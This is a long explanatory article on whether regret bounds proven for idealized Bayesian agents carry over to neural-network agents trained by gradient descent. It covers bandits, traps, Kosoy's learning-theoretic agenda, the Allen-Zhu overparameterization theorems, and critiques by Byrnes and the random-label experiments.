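# Do regret bounds proven for idealized Bayesian agents apply to agents trained by gradient descent?

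## What is a regret bound, and what does it assume?

In learning theory, an agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for its actual environment. Regret arises because an agent makes mistakes while learning about its environment that a fully informed agent would avoid. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret, usually a function of T, the number of steps the agent has taken. In the standard textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace one main branch of the subject to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who disliked clinical trials that kept assigning patients blindly while evidence for one of the drugs built up. The research notebook *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) lists several names for the field, including "online learning" and "prediction with expert advice".

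Many of the guarantees concern idealized Bayesian agents. Such an agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive. It revises the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the policy with the highest expected reward, however much computation that takes. Today's AI agents are neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to a network to lower its error on a small batch of data. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for these agents in general.

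### Environments, policies and regret

At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and a loss function assigns the step a number between 0 and 1. (Many papers use rewards instead, which only reverses the sign.) An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation for every possible history up to and including the agent's latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history up to the latest observation. The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent considers possible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sets out this vocabulary and compares the standard theory with infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's extension of Bayesian theory to hypotheses that leave part of the world unpredicted.

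Write L(π, e) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment e. Then

Regret(π, e) = L(π, e) − min L(π′, e), with the minimum over all policies π′.

The second term is the loss of a policy designed for e by someone who knew e. This is a demanding standard because the learner has to find out which environment it is in while its losses are already being counted. The total can be a plain sum over T steps or a discounted sum, in which a loss t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1. The agent's effective lifetime is then about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or roughly 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

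With a plain sum, the usual aim is sublinear regret, which means that regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. The agent's average step then becomes as good as an informed agent's. With discounting, the aim is for normalized regret to go to zero as γ approaches 1.

Some theorems use a weaker comparator. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a setting with no assumption about how rewards arise, except that they are bounded and do not change in response to the learner's choices. No useful bound holds in that setting against the best possible sequence of actions, so theorists compare the learner with the best single action, repeated throughout. Such a bound is a best-in-class guarantee, which limits the loss relative to the best member of a stated set without guaranteeing that this member performs well.

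### The simplest Bayesian bound

The easiest case is pure prediction. A predictor sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. Its log loss on a step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and zero if it was 1.

A Bayesian predictor with hypotheses h and prior weights w(h) assigns to a whole sequence x the weighted average of what its hypotheses assign:

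ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x).

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log h(x) + log(1/w(h)).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the step-by-step forecasts. The first term on the right is the total log loss of h. The mixture therefore loses at most log(1/w(h)) more than h, for any h in the class. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation in an appendix and shows that predicting with ξ is equivalent to Bayesian updating. Each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to the data so far, and the next forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the new weights.

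With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, so over a million symbols it comes to about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol. Suppose, for example, that each hypothesis predicts one definite string of zeros and ones, and that one of them is right. Whenever the remaining hypotheses split evenly over the next symbol, the excess grows by one bit and half of them are ruled out. This can happen only about ten times before a single hypothesis remains, after which the excess stops growing. If the prior is unequal, the bound depends on the starting weight of the right hypothesis, and a weight of one in a million gives a bound of about 20 bits.

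The bound holds for every sequence of data, whether or not any hypothesis is true. It guarantees only that the mixture predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, so if all thousand hypotheses predict badly, the mixture may too. The bound limits the mixture's distance from the truth only when the class contains the true source of the data.

### From prediction to action

Most of this still holds when the predictor chooses actions that affect only its loss. In Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, the predictor chooses an action at each step and incurs a bounded loss that depends on the action and the next symbol. If the true source is in the class, the Bayesian scheme's total loss stays finite whenever that of a fully informed scheme does, and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as the informed scheme's loss grows. The predictor's actions don't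 change which symbols arrive, and it sees all of them.

Most agents learn only about the actions they try. Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and unknown payoffs. After five pulls of each, the left lever has paid $4 on average and the right lever $2, and ten pulls remain. The left looks better, but the right may only have been unlucky, and the player can find out only by pulling the lever that currently looks worse. The predictor in the previous section never had to make a worse-looking choice to get information. Here exploration can add to regret, and the bounds reflect that. For slot machines that pay 0 or 1, every policy has a worst-case regret that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, and some policies achieve that rate. Ignoring constants, their worst-case regret is around 100 after 10,000 rounds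 and around 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls even though the total keeps rising.

A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. Classes of bandits are learnable, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple method for finite ones. The agent plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. The averages converge by the law of large numbers, and trying the other actions adds less and less loss per step on average.

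Learnability makes a separate demand for each environment. The Bayesian approach combines them into one number by averaging over the prior:

Bayesian regret(π) = Σ w(h) · Regret(π, h).

*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) applies the same definition to slot machines, taking the expected value of ordinary regret when the levers' average payoffs are drawn at random from the prior.

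Bayesian regret is an average, so it can be low even when regret on some hypothesis is high. But for a countable hypothesis class and a prior that gives every hypothesis some weight, Bayesian regret goes to zero if and only if regret goes to zero on each hypothesis. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves both directions. Each term w(h) · Regret(π, h) is at most the whole sum, so the regret on h is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w(h). Since w(h) is fixed and positive, the regret on h goes to zero if the Bayesian regret does. For the converse, given any ε > 0, some finite set of hypotheses holds all but at most ε of the prior's weight. Regret on each of these goes to zero, and the remaining hypotheses contribute at most ε because normalized regret never exceeds 1. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, Bayesian regret goes to zero.

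If a class of hypotheses is learnable, an idealized Bayesian agent's regret provably vanishes on every hypothesis in it. Learnability implies that some family of policies has vanishing Bayesian regret. The Bayes-optimal policy by definition has no more Bayesian regret than any other, so its Bayesian regret vanishes too, and so does its regret on each hypothesis.

The equivalence concerns limits, however, and implies little about the rate of convergence. Dividing by w(h) gives a weak bound when w(h) is small. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that with N equally weighted hypotheses, a bound on Bayesian regret gives a bound for the worst hypothesis that is N times larger. For the thousand hypotheses above, an average regret of 0.001 is compatible with total failure on one of them.

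Finite-time bounds also exist, including for a popular method called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then updates the weights and draws again. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on Bayesian regret for environments with S states and A actions, over K episodes of H steps each. Up to slowly growing factors, the bound's leading term is the square root of S·A·H³·K, so quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles it. The theorem holds for every prior, but only if the agent samples from the exact posterior and follows a policy that is exactly optimal for the hypothesis it drew.

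### Traps

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two buttons, A and B. In environment X, A leads to Heaven, where every later step has loss 0, and B leads to Hell, where every later step has loss 1. In environment Y, the outcomes are reversed. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes X from Y, and after the first press nothing it does affects its loss.

If a policy presses A with probability p, its normalized regret, leaving aside the first step, is 1 − p in X and p in Y. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least one half in at least one environment, however long the agent lives. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives the result for T steps. If both cases are equally likely, no algorithm has expected regret below T/2, even if it knows the whole structure of the problem except which button is which.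 A class that contains both X and Y is therefore not learnable, even with more computing power or a better algorithm.

An uneven prior can make Bayesian regret low even when the agent's regret in one environment is high. If the prior puts 99% of its weight on X, an agent that presses A has a Bayesian regret of only 0.01 but still has the maximum regret in Y.

A trap is a situation from which no later policy can recover good performance, and Hell is the clearest example. Kosoy observes that algorithms with sublinear regret over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, describes a similar dilemma. In general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to become optimal in the long run, because an agent that avoids a possible trap can't rule out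 that exploring it would have led to high reward.

Theorists mostly respond by excluding traps. One common condition is that the environment be "communicating", which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Another approach divides time into episodes and returns the agent to a starting state after each. A subtler approach redefines regret so that the comparison policy starts from the state the agent's own choices have led to. An agent in Hell then incurs no further regret, because all its remaining actions are equally good. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

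A few results allow traps but give the agent a helper. Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes an optimal action with at least some small fixed probability. With finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, the agent's normalized regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^¼. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and measure regret relative to the mentor who helps the agent. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than T, provided that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. In both cases, the helper supplies the information that is missing in the two-button example.

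### The usual assumptions

A typical Bayesian regret bound for agents assumes realizability, the absence of traps, and unlimited computation. Realizability means that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Leike and colleagues satisfy this assumption by using a very large class, such as all computable environments, and explicitly set computational questions aside. Kosoy's research overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), explains that a real agent cannot do the same because its hypotheses must be computationally tractable, while the world is bigger than the agent and contains other agents as complex as it is. The agent's hypothesis class is then misspecified, or nonrealizable, and low regret in environments inside the class does not guarantee good behaviour in environments outside it.

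Exact Bayesian updating requires computing the probability that every hypothesis gives to the data, and choosing the best policy requires planning across all the hypotheses. Shortcuts sometimes exist. Genewein and colleagues use a predictor that averages over exponentially many ways of cutting a sequence into segments, with an overhead that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions priors over small decision processes for which efficient algorithms come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in the long run, but only in environments without traps. If traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a handful of deterministic hypotheses, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

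The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. A larger class is more likely to contain the true environment, but it leaves less prior probability for each hypothesis, requires more computation and admits pairs like X and Y. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, satisfies no regret bound over its hypothesis class, because that class contains all computable environments. A class small enough for a useful bound will probably leave out the real world.

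### Gradient descent, and three ways a bound could carry over

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, which are unrelated to the weights in a prior. The weights start at random values. The training program computes the network's loss on a small batch of examples, works out which direction to change each weight to lower that loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the agent's own attempts, and the steps make actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers commonly stop training at some point and deploy the network with its weights fixed.

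No part of this procedure corresponds by definition to a term in the theorems. At any moment the network has one setting of its weights, whereas a Bayesian agent has a distribution over hypotheses. Nobody specifies a hypothesis class or a prior, and no step multiplies a belief by the probability of the data. The loss on a batch involves no comparison to the best policy for the environment. A theorist can call the functions a network can compute its hypothesis class and interpret its random starting values as defining a prior, but a bound follows only from a proof that training treats them as Bayes' rule would. In a comment on the essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy says that deep reinforcement learning does satisfy bounds of this type, with a prior and a rate of convergence that nobody can yet describe.

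A bound could carry over to a gradient-trained agent in three ways.

SGD might approximate the Bayesian update, so that training produces each network about as often as sampling from a posterior would. Theorems about the posterior would then hold for training, up to some error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies a closely related idea, a generalized Bayesian posterior over a network's weights in which regret replaces the usual loss. If SGD's approximation adds a fixed loss ε on every step, the total excess after T steps is εT, which eventually exceeds any bound that grows like the square root of T.

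Alternatively, the trained network might itself be a low-regret learner. A network with fixed weights can still adapt to earlier parts of its input. Genewein and colleagues describe a training loop that should produce such adaptation. It repeatedly draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and takes a gradient step on the network's log loss in predicting that sequence. The average excess loss of any predictor ρ over the Bayesian mixture ξ of the tasks equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ, a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when ρ = ξ. The best possible network is therefore the Bayesian mixture, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior, and the log(1/w) bound applies to it. An actual network can reach this optimum only if some setting of its weights represents the mixture and training finds that setting. Even then, the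 prior covers only the tasks that the trainers supplied.

A theorem might also assume nothing about the algorithm. The square-root lower bound for slot machines and the T/2 result for Heaven and Hell hold for every policy, so they already limit how well gradient-trained agents can do. No upper bound on regret can hold for every algorithm, because an algorithm may choose badly forever. A guarantee that doesn't specify the training method must therefore rely on something else, such as the trained network's measured performance on fresh data.

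## Why would deep learning have to satisfy a regret bound?

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design is safe. Developers are unlikely to build the idealized Bayesian agents in its theorems, so the agenda needs some link to the agents they do build. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a modest link, in which theorists could use the Bayesian agent as a benchmark and prove how well a non-Bayesian algorithm does in comparison.

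Kosoy replied that her claim was "somewhat stronger than that". Any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes as γ approaches 1, relative to "some natural prior", or it doesn't deserve to be called reasonable. Deep reinforcement learning satisfies such bounds too, she wrote, but nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. (Some copies of the thread omit the commenters' names, but the comment corrects Byrnes's summary of Kosoy's view in the first person.)

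Written out, the claim is that some natural prior w exists for which

Σ w(h) · Regret(π_γ, h) → 0 as γ → 1,

where π_γ is the behaviour of the learning algorithm when it runs with discount γ. The regret includes the mistakes the agent makes during training, as well as those of the finished network. For a countable class, Kosoy is in effect claiming that deep reinforcement learning eventually acts almost optimally in every environment of some natural class. The class can't contain pairs like the two-button environments X and Y. The network would presumably also have to grow as γ approaches 1, because a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount about its environment. Kosoy's comment doesn't go into this.

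### Reasons to expect a guarantee

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy makes the general case for such guarantees by proposing that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. For example, an agent that has learned which lever of a slot machine pays better pulls that lever. Learning which hypothesis is true then means converging to the best behaviour for that hypothesis, and a regret bound limits how long this takes. By this definition, any system that learns satisfies some guarantee over whatever it can learn. But the definition doesn't identify which class of hypotheses a particular network can learn. It is also strict, since an agent that improves enormously but stalls just short of the optimum hasn't learned the fact.

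Kosoy also points to humans, who evolved to do things like gather berries and run away from lions, yet can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying guarantee that holds well beyond the environment that shaped them. This is suggestive, but humans are a single example, and SGD did not produce the human brain.

Another of Kosoy's reasons is that Bayes-optimality alone guarantees little about the actual world. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we observe only one, which isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Without a guarantee for individual environments, she writes, it is unclear why a Bayes-optimal agent would do well in our universe, or why algorithms that do well in it should be Bayes-optimal. So the practical success of neural networks is not by itself evidence that they approximate Bayesian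 agents.

Finally, Kosoy argues that without a theory, experiments on today's systems give little confidence about new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms, and that a theory would help even if it could not predict numbers on its own. This is a good reason to want a theory of deep learning, but it doesn't show that the correct theory would contain a regret bound.

Kosoy makes a more direct argument about neural networks in an interview with Will Petillo. Theorists can prove that one neural network sometimes cannot feasibly learn to imitate another, but networks often succeed on real problems. Kosoy concludes that the real world has properties that make it learnable, or that networks learn some hypothesis class that captures many real phenomena. Nobody has a mathematical description of that class except in very simple cases.

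This seems to be her best reason. Deep learning's success at tasks that are intractable in the worst case needs an explanation, which would presumably describe which tasks training works on. But training could work well on most tasks of some kind without regret going to zero on each of them.

### What Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved

Kosoy's comment cites one mathematical result as a lead. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) proves that SGD can train a large network to predict nearly as well as the best member of a class of smaller networks.

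The training examples are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution. Each unit in a network applies a fixed function, called its activation, to a weighted sum of its inputs. The smaller networks have smooth activations, such as the sine or the sigmoid. The large network uses ReLU, a common activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. OPT is the average loss of the best smaller network on fresh data. It can be above zero, so the theorem doesn't assume that any smaller network fits the data perfectly.

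For two-layer networks, ordinary SGD reaches an expected loss of at most OPT + ε, averaged over training. With common smooth activations, the number of examples it needs grows like 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. The trained network's size hardly affects this number, even though classical theory predicts that a network with more adjustable weights needs more data.

Kosoy's comment refers to the three-layer theorem, which is weaker. With probability at least 99%, the trained network's loss is at most

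(1 + δ) · OPT + ε,

where δ is any fixed constant above zero and up to 1/4. If OPT is 0.2 and δ is 1/4, the bound is 0.25 + ε. More data can reduce ε but not the extra 0.05. The training method also differs from ordinary SGD. It adds random noise, penalizes weights that are concentrated in a few units, and repeatedly scales the network down to help it forget false information picked up earlier. Allen-Zhu and colleagues believe that the noise is unnecessary in practice and that the penalty may be too. Their results do not directly cover the case in which the smaller networks use ReLU as well.

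The two-layer theorem also helps to explain SGD's inductive bias, which is its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. Earlier work had shown that SGD can make a large network memorize random labels. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that when a smaller, smooth network approximately fits the labels, the same procedure finds a network that also does well on new data. SGD provably does nearly as well as the best network in this smooth class, even though nobody programmed the class into it. Kosoy's claim depends on results of this kind, and the theorem shows that they can be proved for gradient descent.

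The theorem is still far from a regret bound for agents, however. It involves no prior and no actions, and what the network does has no effect on the examples it receives. An agent, like the slot-machine player, also needs to explore, and a guarantee about prediction doesn't ensure that it will. Allen-Zhu and colleagues named the extension to more layers as an open direction, and today's agents use networks with far more than three.

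### The frugal universal prior

The closest Kosoy comes to describing the natural prior is an open problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She calls for a "frugal universal prior", or more precisely a family of priors, with these properties:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe, as Occam's razor recommends.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
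- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a feasible amount of time. For example, the time might be polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description and of the agent's history.
- If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn the hypotheses with a good regret bound.

No familiar prior is both rich enough to describe realistic environments and computationally tractable. Efficient algorithms can handle small decision processes, but these have too few states to describe realistic environments. A world of 30 objects with 10 possible states each has 10³⁰ states. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs, which are rich enough but may use unlimited resources or never halt. Kosoy reports that simply limiting their resources doesn't work well either.

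She therefore looks for a language that describes large environments as combinations of simple parts. One candidate places non-interacting processes side by side and arranges processes in a hierarchy of timescales. The best policy can then be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. Cataltepe and Kosoy developed another candidate, which builds automata (simple abstract machines) from diagrams. A short description can define an automaton with exponentially many states, so they wanted a measure of complexity based on the description instead of the number of states. They proved elementary results about which machines part of this language can express and how long those machines take to run.

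But a simple description doesn't guarantee fast learning. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that gives a reward only when the agent types a password of n binary digits. A wrong password sends the agent back to the start, so there are no traps. Describing this environment takes roughly n bits, and typing the password takes n steps, but an agent that doesn't know the password needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to find it. For n = 40, that is about a trillion. Regret still approaches zero as the agent's lifetime grows, but no regret bound that grows only polynomially with description length can hold for all such environments.

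Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, already learn according to a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning would be one way to discover that prior. The main support for this conjecture is that networks handle complicated data with a feasible amount of computation. The three-layer theorem doesn't cover transformers.

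Even so, Kosoy doesn't prioritize deep learning theory. Academic researchers already give it a lot of attention, and breakthroughs might make AI more capable. She told Petillo that nobody knows whether today's algorithms are the ones that will lead to human-level AI. She also wants a theory general enough to include humans, because an AI system might have to learn their values.

### Compositionality

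Kosoy's group is instead studying what makes efficient learning possible. She conjectures that the key missing ingredient is compositionality, the fact that many regularities in the world consist of simpler parts. Her funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists compositional learning theory among the group's main research areas. The theory would show how a learner can exploit compositionality to exponentially reduce the data and computation it needs. It might explain how deep learning generalizes, or lead to competing algorithms with stronger guarantees.

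Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied one possible basis for such a theory. A learner that builds its model one part at a time needs hypotheses that are incomplete. In this setting, a hypothesis h assigns to each situation x a set of allowed outcomes. The laws of physics, for example, limit how quickly a car can accelerate without determining what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set, α. If y is the actual outcome and h* the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

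y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

A learner makes a mistake if its set leaves out the actual outcome (overconfidence) or includes outcomes that the true hypothesis rules out (underconfidence).

Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the hypothesis class. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis predicts a single outcome, the √N case does not occur.

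Incomplete hypotheses can be much harder to learn. Suppose there are 1,000 positions and 1,000 hypotheses, and each hypothesis requires a 1 at its own position but allows 0 or 1 everywhere else. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, a learner can keep its mistakes to about ten. Here even the best learner makes 999 mistakes in the worst case, because a 0 rules out only the hypothesis that required a 1 at that position, and a 1 rules out none.

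The results assume that the true hypothesis is in the class, and they concern prediction, not action. In a forum post about *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy reports that her measure of a class's complexity behaves well under some ways of dividing the class. But her attempts to find efficient compositional algorithms "haven't produced much so far", and she is now more optimistic about other approaches. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds for agents that act on incomplete hypotheses, but does not address computational efficiency. So neither result explains how an efficient method like SGD could achieve low regret in a rich class.

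Other researchers also think that compositionality explains deep learning. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) argues that any efficiently computable function is a composition of functions with only a few inputs each, and that a deep network with sparse connections can therefore approximate it. He thinks this explains why training remains tractable. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) sets aside the details of neural networks and models machine learning with probability distributions that are efficient to compute. But efficient computability is too broad to define the class that Kosoy needs, because it includes the password terminal, which is easy to compute given the password even though no learner can find the password quickly.

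It is also unclear how well networks exploit compositionality. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry write in *When Does Composition Compose?* that modern networks "routinely fail" to understand and produce new combinations of familiar concepts. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues write in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that the theory of this ability is poorly understood, including when dividing a problem into parts makes learning more efficient. If networks learn according to a compositional prior, that prior probably covers only some kinds of composition.

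### What makes a prior natural?

Without the word "natural", Kosoy's claim would be trivial. For any deterministic policy, there is an environment where the loss is 0 as long as the agent follows that policy and 1 forever after it deviates. If the prior puts all its weight on this environment, the policy has zero Bayesian regret. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses a similar problem with inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Any policy is Bayes-optimal, whatever the prior, for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy.

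Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, gives a less contrived reason to describe good agents as Bayesian. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Under fairly mild conditions, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of such policies.

The proof is easy to picture with two environments, where each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses. An agent can choose between policies at random, so the points form a convex region. An admissible policy lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the prior weights for which the policy has the lowest average loss.

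This suggests an argument for Kosoy's claim. If training eliminates policies that do worse than some other policy in every environment, the remaining policies should be close to Bayesian. An approximate version of the theorem holds for finitely many environments. If no single policy beats the trained agent by more than ε in every environment, the agent is within ε of Bayes-optimal for some prior.

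But an agent can be Bayes-optimal for some prior without learning anything. A player who always pulls the left lever, whatever it pays, is admissible, because any policy that sometimes pulls the right lever does worse when the left one is better. This player is Bayes-optimal for a prior that is certain the left lever pays more, but has high regret if the right lever pays more. Wald's theorem also allows a different prior for each value of γ, whereas Kosoy's claim requires a single prior for the whole limit. The theorem therefore doesn't establish her claim, even for agents that are exactly admissible.

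The prior doesn't have to be exactly right, though. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) describes how an agent's regret increases when its prior differs from the true one, by a factor that depends on the ratio between the two. For example, if the agent's prior gives every hypothesis at least a tenth of its true weight, a bound on Bayesian regret becomes at most ten times larger. So the exact weights affect how long learning takes, but in the limit all that matters is which environments have positive weight.

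The relevant class also can't be every function that a large network can represent. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* explains that classical theory guarantees good performance on new data if the hypothesis class is not too complicated for the amount of training data. A class that can fit random labels is too complicated. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) calls uniform regret bounds "often vacuous" for large model classes, meaning too weak to be informative. It proposes bounds that vary with the model's complexity, much as the log(1/w) bound varies with a hypothesis's prior weight.

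### What would refute the claim?

Kosoy's statement about "any reasonable" algorithm is close to a definition. An algorithm without vanishing regret doesn't count as reasonable, so no observation can refute the statement. Her statement about deep reinforcement learning is an empirical claim, but it is hard to test in its current form. No finite experiment can show what happens as γ approaches 1. And if an agent fails in some environment, a defender of the claim can say that the natural prior gives that environment no weight.

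The claim becomes testable if researchers agree in advance on an algorithm and on some environments that any natural prior must include, such as simple slot machines and small mazes without traps. If they didn't fix the algorithm beforehand, a defender could call any algorithm that failed unreasonable. They could then run the algorithm with increasingly long lifetimes and increasingly large networks. If its regret per step kept levelling off above zero, that would be strong evidence against the claim for that algorithm. An algorithm that explores too little would probably fail.

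Even if a bound exists, a developer who wants to predict how a particular agent will behave would need to know whether the agent's environment is in the class the bound covers, how much weight the prior gives that environment, and how quickly regret falls. An agent that has to guess a 40-digit password, for example, could have regret that vanishes in the limit and still fail throughout any realistic lifetime.

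Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography in a reply quoted in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Cryptographers prove that protocols are secure under assumptions they can't prove but are highly confident in. A regret bound for deep learning could likewise be useful before anyone proved it. But cryptographers state their assumptions precisely enough for others to try to break them, and nobody has yet written down a prior and a rate for deep reinforcement learning that others could test this way.

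## What do critics say the Bayesian picture leaves out?

Some critics doubt that Bayesian theory would describe neural networks even if someone wrote down the missing prior and rate. Networks don't appear to work by reweighting hypotheses. The theory also doesn't explain what makes real data learnable, and its simplest bounds don't account for the amount of computation required. In 2026 a group of deep learning theorists proposed looking for laws of training instead of bounds.

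### Learners that hold no hypotheses

Byrnes points out that only a small fraction of reinforcement learning algorithms do anything like Bayesian reasoning. One that doesn't, he says, is deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. After each step, the training program compares the old estimate with a better-informed one: the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor. It then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't store a list of possible environments or their probabilities.

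This alone doesn't count against Kosoy's claim, because a regret bound limits an agent's losses however the agent works internally. The simple method for finite bandits also has no prior, yet its regret vanishes. But for deep Q-learning, someone would have to derive a bound from the details of the algorithm, because the short proof that Bayes' rule allows isn't available.

Byrnes also asks where good hypotheses come from. The simplest Bayesian algorithm starts with every idea it will ever have, and learning only changes the probability it assigns to each one. He suspects that such an algorithm would remain far below human ability because it couldn't invent concepts. Suppose an AI helps someone write a blog post by predicting how each possible next step would turn out. If the writer is about to type an original idea, the AI can predict the consequences only if it has already had the same idea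 and worked through it.

Byrnes argues that this requires reinforcement learning that acts on the system's own thoughts. The system would try out changes to its model of the world and learn which kinds of change lead to reward, much as a player learns which moves win a video game. People seem to do this too, since someone lying still in bed can have a rewarding thought or an idea that overturns an old belief. Programmers might build such a process deliberately, or it might form inside a large network during gradient descent. Either way, the learner would contain a goal-directed search, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

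An idealized Bayesian agent does not need to search for hypotheses, because it has a complete list of them and unlimited computation. A real learner can examine only a tiny part of any rich hypothesis class, so its performance depends on which part it examines. If the search succeeds only when the algorithm has some special feature, no good bound can hold for every algorithm of that type, and any proof of a good bound has to use that feature. Byrnes thinks the proofs would therefore have to deal explicitly with problems such as a system pursuing the wrong goal, and he calls it "a big 'if'" whether anyone can prove such bounds at all.

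Kosoy's claim covers any reasonable algorithm, so it includes algorithms that search in this way, provided they perform well. Byrnes's argument is therefore mostly about how hard the bound would be to prove, and it doesn't show that the bound is false. His evidence is limited to the human brain, the possibility that neural networks do something similar, and the analogy with video games, and he describes his own confidence as "low".

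### Real labels and random labels

A different objection rests on an experiment. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on a standard dataset called CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then trained the same networks on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". They didn't change the training settings. These are the results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways of discouraging memorization:

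| Network | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks memorized the random labels and learned nothing that applied to new images. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, memorizing them took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the real labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share they randomized. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

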